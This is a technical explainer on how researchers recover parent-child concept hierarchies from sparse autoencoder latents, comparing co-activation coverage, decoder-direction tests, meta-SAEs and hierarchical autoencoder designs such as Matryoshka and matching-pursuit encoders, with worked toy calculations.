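A reference work can include categories that the model doesn't represent. Between *dog* and *animal*, WordNet lists *canine*, *carnivore*, *placental*, *vertebrate* and others. If an autoencoder has no latent for placental mammals, the model may have no such feature.

Reference works also leave out most of what a model might represent. The three hierarchies that Peng and colleagues borrowed supply 756 pairs of adjacent categories. Searching their largest Gemini autoencoder for latents that tend to fire together, without using any labels, they found 114,762 candidate pairs. Some, such as *cheese* and *cheddar*, could come from an encyclopedia. But within the *food* hierarchy they also found latents that a test based on WordNet would ignore, including one for nutritional information, others for questions about the calories in fast food, and one that fires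 on the sentence "Percent Daily Values are based on a 2,000 calorie diet".

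## Finding parents from which latents fire together

Researchers can look for parents without any labels by measuring activation coverage. They run a large sample of text through the model and the autoencoder, record which latents fire on each token, and calculate for each pair of latents

coverage(p, c) = tokens where p and c both fire / tokens where c fires

In Cao and colleagues' version, p counts as a parent of c if the coverage is above a chosen threshold. Suppose an elephant latent fires on 200 tokens and an animal latent fires on 190 of them. The coverage is 0.95, so the animal latent counts as a parent if the threshold is 0.8.

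The test also needs asymmetry, because two latents that fire on almost the same tokens cover each other. If one fires on 1,000 tokens, the other fires on 950, and they share 900, coverage is 0.90 in one direction and 0.95 in the other, so each latent would count as the other's parent. Researchers can avoid this by requiring low coverage in the reverse direction. If the animal latent fires on 20,000 tokens in total, the elephant latent covers less than 1 per cent of them.

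Both directions have the same numerator, so

P(p | c) / P(c | p) = P(p) / P(c)

In the example both ratios are 100, so which latent counts as the parent depends only on which fires more often. Coverage shows that two latents are associated, but beyond this difference in frequency it gives no evidence about which is more general.

### An idea from document search

The method is older than sparse autoencoders. Sanderson and Croft (1999), in *Deriving concept hierarchies from text*, used it to arrange words from search results into nested menus, so that people could see what a set of documents was about. For each query they took the 500 top-ranked documents, selected about 2,400 words and phrases, and compared every pair. At first they made x the parent of y only if

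P(x | y) = 1 and P(y | x) < 1

where the probabilities are shares of documents. Many good pairs narrowly failed because a few documents contained y without x, so they lowered the first requirement to 0.8, a value they chose by looking at examples. About 200 pairs per query passed.

Using documents from a single query also reduced the problem of words with several meanings, since "battery" is unlikely to mean an assault in articles about electric cars. A sample of general text for a language model lacks this advantage, although a latent, unlike a word count, can respond to just one sense of a word.

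In the menus for a query about polio, "Salk", the name of a vaccine's inventor, appeared under both "polio" and "vaccine", which is reasonable. "Fauci", the name of an AIDS researcher, appeared under "virus" when "AIDS" would have been better. Sanderson and Croft did not require a term to relate to its grandparent as it did to its parent. In an example they borrowed from an earlier researcher, Captain Ahab is a ship's captain, and a ship's captain is a profession, but it is less clear how Captain Ahab relates to "profession".

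Eight people, two of them relatives of the researchers, then judged pairs from 50 of these hierarchies. They also judged randomly matched pairs from the same documents, again with the more frequent term as the parent.

| Judgement | Pairs found by coverage | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Interesting | 67% | 51% |
| Of those, child is a type of the parent | 23% | 8% |
| Of those, child is an aspect of the parent | 49% | 47% |
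| Of those, relation unclear | 19% | 43% |

Compared with frequency alone, coverage nearly tripled the share of "type of" relations but barely raised the share of "aspect of" relations. The random pairs did well partly because any two terms from documents on the same subject are likely to seem connected. High ratings from human judges are therefore hard to interpret without random pairs for comparison.

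### Masked cosine similarity

A common variant, masked cosine similarity, also accounts for how strongly the latents fire. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al., 2023) introduced this measure. It computes the cosine similarity between two latents' activations on the tokens where the first is active, repeats this for the tokens where the second is active, and keeps the larger value. The result is the same whichever latent comes first, so it cannot identify the parent.

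In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) made the measure directed by using only the tokens where the candidate child is active. They also multiplied it by the ratio of the two latents' maximum activations, hoping to give less weight to latents that barely fire. They set the threshold at 0.6.

If activations are reduced to 1 for firing and 0 for not firing, the directed measure is the square root of coverage. Suppose the child fires on n tokens and the parent fires on a share s of them, which is the coverage. The dot product of the two lists is sn, and their lengths are √n and √(sn), so the cosine is √s. A coverage of 0.8 gives a cosine of about 0.89, and both measures rank every pair in the same order.

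The two measures differ when strengths vary. If a child fires at strengths 1, 2 and 3 on three tokens and its parent does the same, coverage and cosine are both 1. If the parent fires at 3, 2 and 1 instead, coverage is still 1 but the cosine falls to 0.71. Soft absorption produces this second pattern, so masked cosine similarity can give a true pair a lower score. Cao and colleagues compared four versions of the measure, made by including or leaving out strengths and scaling. On their autoencoders, the version with neither found the largest number of coherent pairs, and the version with both found the smallest.

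Bussmann and colleagues also searched across autoencoders of different sizes, starting from a latent in a small one, finding its children in a larger one, and then finding the children of those in one larger still. This can get around some absorption, because a general latent in the small autoencoder may still fire on inputs that its counterpart in the larger one misses. But small autoencoders are also more prone to hedging, so the supposed parent may already contain traces of its children. Bussmann and colleagues present the resulting trees as targeted explorations of possible absorption, not as a complete map of what the autoencoder learned.

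### From pairs to a graph

Drawing an arrow from each accepted parent to its children produces a graph. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), an early example, builds such a graph for vectors that represent whole scientific texts. It starts from latents with no parent and follows the arrows down to collect "feature families". The children in a family should fire with the parent but rarely with one another.

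Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, built a fuller version for images. Their system divides each picture into 196 patches and uses an autoencoder with 8,192 latents, of which about 12 are active on each patch. They calculated the following for every pair of latents, over a training set of about two billion patches:

C(p, c) = sum of c's activations where p and c both fire / sum of c's activations wherever c fires

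C is coverage with each input weighted by how strongly the child fires on it. If the child fires on four inputs at strengths 5, 3, 1 and 1, and the parent fires only on the first two, ordinary coverage is 0.5 but C is 0.8. The parent's absence lowers C less on inputs where the child fires weakly.

Wittenmayer and colleagues drew an arrow wherever C was at least 0.75. They chose this threshold by inspecting the results and taking the lowest value that avoided spurious children. The graph has no separate rule about direction, so near-duplicate latents could point at each other. But they report that the result is typically a directed acyclic graph (one-way arrows with no loops), in which a concept can have several parents.

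Cows often stand in fields, so if the researchers had counted by whole picture, *field* might have become a parent of *cow*. Counting by patch makes this less likely because the two concepts usually occupy different patches. Counting by token instead of by document should help with text in the same way, though probably less, because a token's activation also contains information about the text before it. For example, a latent for travel writing could fire on every word of a guidebook.

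To evaluate the graph, Wittenmayer and colleagues showed paid online workers the images that most activated each latent in a pair. The workers rated how closely related the latents were in 990 pairs from the graph and 110 random pairs, and scored most of the graph's pairs as "mostly" or "fully" related. However, the random pairs are a weak baseline because the researchers used them to detect careless workers. They excluded anyone who rated a random pair above 3 out of 5, which guaranteed low scores for random pairs among the remaining workers. In Sanderson and Croft's study, by contrast, the judges found half of the random pairs interesting.

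The workers rated the relationship but did not choose which concept was the parent. To check the direction, Wittenmayer and colleagues gave 1,000 pairs to the language model GPT-5.5. It labelled both concepts coherent in 727 pairs and identified a clear parent in 376 of these, matching the graph in 300. The researchers report this as 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But the model found no clear parent in the other 351, so it matched the graph's direction in only 41 per cent of the 727 pairs.

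The definition was also loose. The instructions to the model gave *tail* as a child of *dog*, although cats have tails too. A coverage test on varied pictures should reject that pair.

### Cleaning up the graph

Grandien and colleagues used the same method to compare six kinds of autoencoder, again on images, and added several steps:

1. Discard latents that fire on fewer than 20 of the 500,000 inputs used to build the graph.
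2. Draw an arrow wherever C is at least 0.9.
3. Remove small, isolated groups by keeping only top-level latents with at least five descendants, together with those descendants.
4. Remove any latent whose children make up 5 per cent or more of the dictionary, which here means about 307 children.
5. Remove every arrow that a longer path makes redundant, a step called transitive reduction. If *animal* points to *bird* and *bird* points to *chicken*, the arrow from *animal* to *chicken* goes.

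Even with a minimum of 20 firings, a parent can reach a coverage of 0.9 by chance. If its true coverage of a child is 0.75 and the child fires on 20 inputs, the parent will fire on at least 18 of them about 9 per cent of the time. A dictionary of 6,144 latents has almost 38 million ordered pairs, so even rare coincidences could add many arrows.

Transitive reduction makes the graph easier to read, but a path in the graph does not guarantee coverage between the latents at its two ends. Suppose a mammal latent fires on 1,000 inputs, and the animal latent fires on 900 of them. An elephant latent fires on 50 inputs, of which the mammal latent fires on 45 and the animal latent on none. Both arrows pass with coverage of 0.9, so *animal* is the grandparent of *elephant*, although their latents never fire together. Here the path recovers a true relation that absorption had hidden, but a path can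 also link two unrelated concepts through a third in the same way.

For an ordinary TopK autoencoder trained on CLIP, a model that links pictures with text, the finished graph contained about a third of the latents. One group from a Matryoshka autoencoder placed chickens under birds, and roosters, hens and eggs under chickens. It also placed angels under birds, probably because of their wings. Another group from the same autoencoder put swimming pools and billiard tables under one concept, *pool*. Grandien and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's training on language, in which the two share a word. If so, the grouping correctly reflects how CLIP relates them, even though they are not kinds of the same thing.

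One autoencoder produced no graph on CLIP. It uses matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time, each to explain what the earlier ones left over. Once a general latent has fired, a similar but narrower one has less left to explain, so the two seldom fire together. All six autoencoders used activations from the same model, so an empty graph is not evidence that the model lacks a hierarchy.

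### Four candidate pairs

The made-up example below shows which mistakes come from coverage itself and which a simple correction can remove. The base rate is the share of all tokens on which the candidate parent fires, and the coverage threshold is 0.8.

| Candidate parent and child | True pair? | Parent's base rate | Coverage | Accepted? | Coverage divided by base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
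| *Animal* and *elephant*, no absorption | Yes | 0.02 | 1.00 | Yes | 50 |
| *Animal* and *elephant*, full absorption | Yes | 0.02 | 0 | No | 0 |
| A latent active on 90% of tokens, and *elephant* | No | 0.90 | 0.90 | Yes | 1 |
| *Travel* and *glacier* | No | 0.05 | 0.85 | Yes | 17 |

Coverage gives the right answer only for the pair without absorption. It accepts the dense latent, which fires on so many tokens that it is active on about 90 per cent of any other latent's tokens by chance. At this threshold, the dense latent would become a parent of nearly every other latent in the dictionary.

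Dividing by the base rate removes that error. The result, known as lift, is 1 when the parent is just as likely to fire on the child's tokens as on any others. But lift cannot replace coverage, because it equals P(p and c) / (P(p) P(c)), which is symmetric and so cannot show which latent is the parent. Lift also has a lower maximum for broad parents. A punctuation latent that fires on 12 per cent of tokens cannot have a lift above 8.3, even with a comma latent that it covers completely. A cut-off high enough to exclude *travel* and *glacier* would also exclude punctuation and commas. Lift is therefore more useful as a second condition alongside coverage, with a cut-off not far above 1.

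The correction doesn't help when a pair is fully absorbed, as in the four-feature experiment by Chanin and colleagues, because the two latents never fire together. If partial absorption stops the parent from firing on a tenth of the child's tokens, coverage falls to 0.9 and the pair still passes, but if the share exceeds a fifth, the pair fails. The result can therefore depend on the autoencoder. For example, the latents for "a" and "ab" that Peng and colleagues studied would fail in their autoencoder with 2,048 latents but pass in their largest.

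The correction does not remove the pairing of *travel* and *glacier* either, because the two really are associated. Lowering the threshold to recover partly absorbed pairs would admit more topics like travel, while raising it would lose more true parents. Measuring coverage separately in several kinds of text would be a better check. The travel latent should rarely fire on glaciers in geology papers, whereas a working animal latent should fire on elephants in both novels and zoology textbooks. For abstract concepts, it may be hard to find text without the suspected correlate.

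### Two failures in trained autoencoders

Cao and colleagues documented both kinds of false parent in autoencoders they trained on layer 5 of GPT-2 small. Latent 3098 fires on about 20 per cent of tokens, and its decoder points roughly along the direction in which the model's activations vary most. Those tokens have no evident meaning in common, yet the latent has perfect coverage of most of the interpretable, less frequent latents that the method lists as its children.

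This is harder to correct than the dense latent in the made-up example. A latent that fires on 20 per cent of tokens should cover an unrelated latent only about 20 per cent of the time. If it covers that latent every time, the lift is 5, the same as for a meaningful parent with the same base rate. Grandien and colleagues' limit on the number of children might remove latent 3098, but it would also remove a real concept with as many children.

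The other false parent is latent 1343, the time latent whose supposed children include a political one. Its other two children, one of which represents "Monday", are specialised cases of time. The political latent, 15275, passes as a child because coverage treats any activation above zero as firing, so the time latent's weak activations on words such as "Republican" count in full. The weighting in *CFM* would not help, because it depends on the child's activation strength, not the parent's.

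Counting the parent only when it fires at, say, a quarter of its usual strength or more could reject true parents as well as false ones, because soft absorption weakens true parents. The rule would probably remove the political latent and so reject "Republican" as a kind of time, but it could also reject *elephant* as a kind of animal. In the toy experiment with varying strengths, it would have rejected the true parent.

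These two examples come from Tree SAEs, the design that Cao and colleagues propose, which lets a latent fire only if its assigned parent does. This guarantees perfect coverage for assigned pairs, so the examples may overstate how often ordinary autoencoders produce such errors. Cao and colleagues also found the problem in a Matryoshka autoencoder, where a latent had 98 per cent coverage by a parent that represented something completely different. In their example from a TopK autoencoder, however, all five children with coverage above 0.98 were related to the parent.

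Cao and colleagues sampled 100 parent latents from TopK autoencoders and, for each one, listed the 20 latents it covered best. On average, the higher the coverage, the more often the parent's decoder pointed towards the child's concept.

They argue that coverage is necessary but not sufficient, and combine it with a condition on the latents' directions. Another of their examples shows why they did not rely on directions alone. Latent 4002 fires on "Mon" and "Poly", apparently as prefixes for numbers, but its decoder is closer than the time latent's to the direction for "Monday". The prefix latent would therefore be the better candidate for the parent of "Monday" if direction were the only test.

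## Finding parents from feature directions

Absorption can stop a parent latent from firing with its child, but the parent's direction then becomes part of the child latent's decoder vector. Researchers can therefore also look for parents in the latents' vectors. They can compare encoder and decoder directions, break a direction into parts, or estimate a direction from the child latent's firings and compare it with candidate parents.

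### The asymmetry that absorption leaves

Chanin and colleagues suggested letting absorption happen and using it to recover hierarchies. In their toy model, if f₁ is the parent's direction and f₂ the child's, full absorption gives the latents these directions:

| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent latent | f₁ − f₂ | f₁ |
| Child latent | f₂ | f₁ + f₂ |

The two decoders have a cosine of 0.71, and the two encoders have a cosine of −0.71. Without absorption, both cosines are zero. A search could therefore look for pairs of features whose decoders have a positive cosine and whose encoders have a negative one.

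Nobody appears to have tried this proposal, and Chanin and colleagues warned that encoders and decoders may differ for other reasons. In a forum comment, k uhlig quoted one such reason from Anthropic, which found that latents with similar decoders had encoders offset from each other to prevent crosstalk. For example, if a model's own directions for *violin* and *viola* have a cosine of 0.71, the two encoders need a cosine of −0.71, the same value as in the table, to respond to each feature without interference from the other. For a single pair, the encoders therefore add no information beyond the decoders, and two similar instruments look like a parent and an absorbed child.

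The vectors also don't show which latent is the parent. If both decoders have length 1 and the encoders are scaled to match, swapping the two latents leaves every length and angle unchanged. Firing frequency doesn't reliably identify the parent either, because absorption distorts it. If a parent feature is present on 25 per cent of inputs and its child on 15 per cent, the absorbed parent latent fires on only 10 per cent, less often than the child latent.

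When several children have absorbed the same parent, comparing their decoders helps identify it. The parent's decoder has a cosine of 0.71 with each child's, while any two children's decoders have a cosine of 0.5 because both contain the parent's direction. The parent is therefore the latent closest to all the others. But a search with a threshold below 0.5 would also link the children to one another.

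This clue is strongest in the autoencoders where coverage fails. In the toy hierarchy of *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, an ordinary autoencoder showed absorption and high similarity between parent and child latents, while a Matryoshka autoencoder kept its parent latents active and showed little overlap. The clue may also weaken in very large dictionaries if parent latents reappear there, as they did for some letters in Peng and colleagues' experiments.

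It is unclear how much encoder-decoder asymmetry real autoencoders have. Zhang and colleagues compared encoders and decoders at layer 6 of Pythia-160M, using the latents that responded most consistently to WordNet families. The median cosine between a latent's encoder and its own decoder was 0.94, whereas full absorption in the toy model gives 0.71 for both latents. This suggests that the typical asymmetry is small, though a median could hide a minority of strongly absorbed latents. They also cite the 0.94 as evidence against hedging, but hedging changes the encoder and decoder in the same way, so it would leave this cosine high.

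A search that uses only decoders could also mistake a latent that detects almost nothing for a parent. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that a decoder can lie in the right direction while its latent almost never fires, because only a limited number of latents can be active at once and others usually take those places.

### Splitting a latent into parts

Researchers can look for components that many latents' decoder directions share, instead of comparing latents in pairs. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by training a meta-SAE on the decoder directions of an autoencoder with 49,152 latents for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The meta-SAE learned to reconstruct each direction from a dictionary of 2,304 meta-latents, using about four on average.

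| Latent | Meta-latents that rebuild it |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | Scientists and their work; fame; outer space; things German; electricity; an initial capital E |
| Rugby | Sports activities; an initial R; Ireland; sports leagues; activities and actions |
| Android operating system | Operating systems; mobile phones; cities in California |

Many of these parts are parents in the sense that being Einstein logically implies them. Einstein was a scientist, was famous and was born in Germany, so a sparse autoencoder can be sparser if the Einstein latent adds all of these directions when it fires. The capital E part suggests that the latent had absorbed a first-letter feature and that the meta-SAE found this without letter labels.

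But the lists mix parents with associations. For Android, operating systems are a parent, while Californian cities are an association, since the company behind Android is based in California. The meta-SAE cannot separate the two relations because it receives only the decoder directions, not data on when each latent fires. A person reading the list has to decide which parts the concept implies.

Leask and colleagues tested whether the parts describe their latents. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini the explanations of a latent's parts and asked it to pick that latent from five options. It chose correctly for 73 per cent of 1,000 latents, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The four wrong options were random latents, however, so a single part such as "sports activities" could be enough to identify a rugby latent. The test therefore shows that the parts are relevant to the latent, but it doesn't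 show that they are its parents.

The meta-SAE explained 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions. Substantial unexplained variance is expected, because a dictionary of 2,304 directions cannot store a separate child-specific part for each of 49,152 latents. In the toy model, that part accounts for half of the squared length of an absorbing decoder, and the parent's direction accounts for the other half.

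A parent found in this way is a meta-latent, and the original dictionary may have no latent for it. Leask and colleagues found that meta-latents resemble the latents of smaller autoencoders trained directly on the model. When they replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from a smaller autoencoder and retrained the encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse. So the parent of the Einstein latent may be easier to find in a smaller dictionary than in the original one.

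Comparing lists of parts could also show which of two latents is broader. If every part of one latent is also a part of another, the one with fewer parts is a candidate parent. In an earlier version of this research, the team trained one meta-SAE on autoencoders of eight sizes. A latent for the word "talk" had a single part, for talking and speaking. In the next larger autoencoder, it split into seven narrower latents. The one for "talk" as a noun had the same part plus two more, for verbs used as nouns and for conversations.

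This rule can fail because a meta-SAE is itself a sparse autoencoder and can also have absorption. If it has meta-latents for both *scientist* and *physicist*, the *scientist* meta-latent may not activate on latents for physicists. The list for a particular physicist would then lack *scientist*, and the rule would miss the relation.

Researchers can also use a meta-SAE to prevent latents from containing one another's directions. Chanin and colleagues hoped that extensions of the method would reduce absorption. *MetaSAEs* (2026) trains a meta-SAE alongside the main autoencoder and penalises decoder directions that the meta-SAE can easily rebuild. On GPT-2 large, this raised the latents' automated interpretability scores by 7.6 per cent but made reconstruction slightly worse. If the penalty removes parents' directions from their children, a later search of the decoders would lack the evidence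 it needs.

### Merging groups of neurons

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, work in the opposite direction and merge narrow features into broader ones. They also do without autoencoders. Each layer of a language model contains a block of neurons called an MLP, and they record those neurons' activations on a set of texts in a matrix A. They then look for two smaller matrices such that

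A ≈ Z₀Y₀

Each column of Z₀ is a feature, defined as a weighted group of neurons. Y₀ gives the amount of each feature on each token, and these amounts cannot be negative. The method usually keeps only the largest 1 per cent of the weights in each feature, so that the groups stay small.

The next step treats the features themselves as data and factorises them again with fewer columns:

Z₀ ≈ Z₁Y₁

Z₁ contains broader features, and Y₁ gives how much each one contributes to each narrower feature. Repeated factorisation of GPT-2 small on sentences about units of time produced features for individual weekdays, then parts of the week, then days in general.

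Shafran and colleagues checked this hierarchy by amplifying groups of neurons in GPT-2 Large and measuring the change in the logits of the seven day names. Neurons shared by all the weekday features raised every day's logit, by 4.7 to 6.0. Neurons exclusive to one day raised that day's logit by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered most of the others. In a few cases they also raised a neighbouring day's logit. Saturday's neurons, for example, raised Sunday's by 0.7. This is good evidence that the model builds the names of days from a part common to all of them and a part specific to each.

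For a broader test, Shafran and colleagues asked GPT-4o for 50 nouns and looked up related concepts in ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge such as the fact that a tyre is part of a car. Another language model wrote five sentences for each related concept, for a total of 873. They factorised the activations into 500 features, then merged these into 200.

A narrow feature counted as a child if it made up at least 2.5 per cent of a broad feature's total weight across the 500 narrow features. This threshold is 12.5 times the 0.2 per cent that each would have if the weight were divided equally, and it limits each parent to at most 40 children.

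They then amplified each feature separately on 20 prompts and recorded which tokens gained the most. The main score is the share of the children's top 10 tokens that were also among the parent's top 50. The control used random pairs instead of the true ones.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Parents tested, each with at least two children | 93 | 67 |
| Children's tokens also raised by the parent | 46% | 37% |
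| Same score for random pairs | 5% | 0% |
| Average score for one child at a time | 47% | 38% |

The children's top tokens hardly overlapped, so the parents' scores don't come from several copies of the same child. The average for individual children also shows that no single child accounts for the result.

But the random pairs are a weak control because the method builds a broad feature from patterns in its children. If it merged *tyre* and *parsley* into one feature that pointed halfway between them, amplifying that feature would probably make tokens for both more likely, even though the model has no concept that covers both. A better control would merge unrelated features and test the results in the same way.

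The method also fixes in advance which features are parents, since every feature in the smaller set is broader by definition. Some of the merged features shared grammar rather than meaning. The factorisation uses no labels, but the sentences came from relations that people had recorded, so the experiment doesn't show which hierarchies would emerge from ordinary text.

### The reconstruction condition

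Cao and colleagues combine coverage with a condition on directions, which uses this score:

S = min(d* · d_c, d* · d_p)

Here d_c and d_p are the decoder directions of the candidate child and parent, and d* is meant to be the true direction of the child's concept. Cao and colleagues estimate d* by training a linear probe to separate the tokens on which the child latent fires from all other tokens. The score is high only if d_c and d_p both point towards d*, which means both latents help to reconstruct the child's concept.

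The method uses the child latent's firings instead of human labels, so it can test any pair in a dictionary, including concepts that nobody has named. But it assumes that the child latent fires on the right examples. If a supposed deception latent actually fires on discussions of deception, the probe will learn the direction for those discussions, and their parents will score high.

Cao and colleagues show that the child's encoder does not work as d*, even though it determines when the child latent fires. Training turns the child's encoder away from the parent's decoder to avoid counting the same information twice, so their dot product is close to zero for both true and false parents. The same happens in the toy model, where the child's encoder is f₂ and the parent's decoder is f₁.

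The condition worked as intended for the dense latent 3098. Cao and colleagues trained probes for the ten latents that it covered best. Its decoder had low similarity to all ten, ranking only within the top 20,000 of the dictionary's 24,576 latents. The time latent scored well for "Monday" but much lower for the political latent that was wrongly identified as its child based on coverage.

The larger evaluation used a ranking instead of the score, and accepted a pair only if both decoders were among the five in the whole dictionary most similar to the probe. This avoids choosing a threshold for S, but five places may be too few for a concept with several levels of ancestors. For "Monday", the true parent, the time latent, came third, one place behind the latent for number prefixes. Three more latents like that one ranking above it would have pushed it out of the top five.

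### The same pair with and without absorption

A made-up calculation using the probabilities from the four-feature experiment shows how the signals differ. Parent and child are both present on 5 per cent of inputs, and the parent alone on 20 per cent. For simplicity, d* is the difference in means, the average activation where the child latent fires minus the average elsewhere.

We can write each vector as a pair of numbers, the amount of the parent's direction followed by the amount of the child's. The average vector is (1, 1) on the 5 per cent of inputs where the child latent fires. On the other 95 per cent, the parent is present about 21 per cent of the time, so the average is (0.21, 0). The difference between the two averages is (0.79, 1), which becomes (0.62, 0.78) when scaled to length 1.

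Without absorption, the parent's decoder is (1, 0) and the child's is (0, 1). Their dot products with d* are 0.62 and 0.78, so S is 0.62. With full absorption, the child's decoder becomes (0.71, 0.71) and its dot product rises to 0.99, but the parent's dot product and S both stay at 0.62. The table also includes two false pairs from the earlier discussion of coverage, whose directions are also assumed to be perpendicular.

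| Candidate parent and child | Coverage | Cosine between decoders | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Animal* and *elephant*, no absorption | 1 | 0 | 0.62 |
| *Animal* and *elephant*, full absorption | 0 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| A latent active on 90% of all tokens, and *elephant* | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| *Travel* and *glacier* | 0.85 | 0 | 0.62 |

Coverage finds the true pair only when there is no absorption, while decoder similarity finds it only when there is. Measurements by Cao and colleagues fit the case without absorption. Among pairs with perfect coverage, the mean absolute cosine between decoders was 0.060 in a TopK autoencoder and 0.044 in the Tree SAE they designed. Random directions in GPT-2 small would average about 0.03. A search for overlapping decoders would therefore return mostly different pairs from a search for latents that fire together.

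The reconstruction score stays high despite absorption because the child latent still fires on the right inputs. But Cao and colleagues also require high coverage, so their full test would reject the absorbed pair. Without that requirement, the prefix latent would pass as a parent of "Monday".

*Travel* and *glacier* also score 0.62, the same as the true pair. Travel is present on 85 per cent of the glacier latent's tokens and about 5 per cent of other tokens, so the difference in means contains much of the travel direction. The condition removes latents that are active everywhere, but it cannot distinguish a concept's parent from another concept that usually appears with it.

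The score also doesn't reliably show which latent is the parent. Without absorption, reversing the roles of *animal* and *elephant* lowers it from 0.62 to 0.20, which correctly identifies *animal* as the parent. With full absorption, reversing them raises it to 0.66, so the elephant latent looks slightly more like the parent. This happens because the animal latent now fires only on other animals, and the elephant latent's decoder contains enough of the animal direction to match them.

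These figures depend on the use of a difference in means. In the toy model, the child's direction is enough to separate the two groups perfectly. A logistic probe trained for long enough without regularisation would converge to that direction alone, and the true pair's score would fall towards zero. Cao and colleagues' probes on GPT-2 small evidently kept some of the shared direction, since the time latent ranked third for "Monday". Still, how a probe is trained affects which parents pass, so scores from different probes may not be comparable.

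Hedging or an L0 that is too low can produce the same decoder overlap as absorption, even when two features are only correlated. The encoders help distinguish hedging from absorption, because an absorbing child latent has the parent's direction only in its decoder, while a hedging latent has it in both its encoder and decoder. A pair that passes this check could still be two similar concepts, such as *violin* and *viola*, whose directions overlap in the model itself.

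## Autoencoders that build the hierarchy during training

Absorption damages the evidence used to search a finished dictionary for hierarchy. Several groups have instead changed how the autoencoder works or trains, so that general latents keep firing alongside specific ones. Some designs only encourage a mixture of general and specific latents, which a separate search must still pair up. Others assign each specific latent to a parent.

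| Design | What changes | Does it name each child's parent? |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | Small dictionaries inside larger ones must each reconstruct the activation | No |
| Matching pursuit | The encoder picks latents one at a time, each to explain what is left over | No |
| H-SAE | Every top-level latent has a small dictionary of its own | Yes, with two levels |
| HiSAE | As in H-SAE, but several latents can fire under one parent | Yes, with two levels so far |
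| Tree SAE | A latent can fire only if its assigned parent fires | Yes, with up to four levels so far |

### Matryoshka autoencoders

In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann and colleagues train several dictionaries at once, each inside the next like Russian dolls. In their main experiment, the smallest dictionary consists of the first 2,048 latents and the next of the first 6,144, followed by 14,336, 30,720 and finally all 65,536. Each has to reconstruct the activation without help from the latents outside it. Apart from a small term that revives inactive latents, the loss is the sum of their errors:

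loss = Σ |a − â_m|²

Here m runs over the five sizes, and â_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents.

To see why this keeps general latents active, suppose the smallest dictionary has an animal latent but no elephant latent. Absorption needs the elephant latent to supply the animal direction, so it can't work in this dictionary. If the two directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the dictionary's squared error on an elephant is 1 when the animal latent fires and 2 when it doesn't. In the four-feature experiment, parent and child occurred together on 5 per cent of inputs, so full absorption would add 0.05 to the loss, and training would favour it only if it saved more than that in sparsity.

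The protection works only between dictionaries of different sizes. If *animal* and *mammal* are both among the first 2,048 latents, every reconstruction that can use one can also use the other, so the mammal latent can still absorb the animal direction. Drawing the sizes at random during training removes these fixed boundaries. Bussmann and colleagues tried this on Gemma 2 2B, but random sizes did no better than fixed ones, and slightly worse on some evaluations.

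The small dictionary also creates the conditions for hedging, because it has too few latents for all the features. Consider one inner latent and one outer latent, with the same probabilities as before and no sparsity penalty. If the inner latent turns towards the child by an angle θ, the two errors add up to

2p₁₀ sin²θ + p₁₁(1 − sin 2θ)

The outer latent can correct the reconstruction when both features are present, but not when the parent is alone, because that would require a negative activation. The total is smallest when tan 2θ = p₁₁/p₁₀, which makes θ about 7 degrees. The animal latent then contains about 0.12 times as much *elephant* as *animal*, half as much as a single latent would without an outer dictionary.

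Giving the inner dictionary's error less weight would reduce hedging, but it would also penalize absorption less. In their work on hedging, Chanin and colleagues studied this trade-off with one parent feature and three child features. They started each autoencoder at the correct solution and let training move it away under different weights. Bussmann and colleagues, working on Gemma, weighted each error by the number of latents its dictionary added, which favours the larger dictionaries. Reconstruction improved, but absorption got worse.

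In their own toy hierarchy, with 20 latents for 20 features, Matryoshka training kept the parent latents active, but ordinary training did not. The Matryoshka latents matched the true directions closely but not exactly, as one would expect if some hedging remained.

They found a similar contrast in a small language model trained on children's stories. In an ordinary autoencoder with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In a version with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka autoencoder with 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", as well as a general one that still fired on both names.

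For Gemma 2 2B, they compared the design with BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents across a batch of tokens. These are the results at an L0 of 40:

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| First-letter absorption | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

Training took about 50 per cent longer. The decoders overlapped less. In a separate comparison, a meta-SAE explained 42 per cent of the variance in Matryoshka decoder directions, against 55 per cent for BatchTopK.

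Bussmann and colleagues found no such advantage in models trained only on games of chess or Othello, where the state of the board provides exact labels. Matryoshka autoencoders recovered board features about as well as other designs at low L0 and slightly worse at high L0. They give these results less weight because the chess model's activations have only 512 dimensions, so an L0 of 150 or more uses a large share of its capacity.

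Matryoshka training orders latents roughly from general to specific, but it doesn't connect them. A latent for a common word can come early because it reduces the error on many tokens, even if it has no children. Bussmann and colleagues drew their trees from a separate search using masked cosine similarity, and where a latent had several possible parents, they showed only the best match.

### Choosing latents one after another

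Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, change the encoder instead of the loss. An ordinary encoder calculates all its latents' activations at once. Theirs uses matching pursuit, an older algorithm that works in steps:

1. Start with the whole activation as the residual, the part still to explain.
2. Find the latent whose direction has the largest dot product with the residual.
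3. Use that dot product as the latent's activation, and subtract the latent's contribution from the residual.
4. Repeat until the residual is small enough or the encoder reaches its limit on steps.

After each subtraction, the residual is perpendicular to the direction just used, so the next latent explains something the previous one did not. Costa and colleagues designed this for hierarchies in which parents and children are perpendicular, as Park and colleagues found, while siblings may overlap. The order in which latents fire does not show which parent goes with which child, so finding the pairs still requires a separate search.

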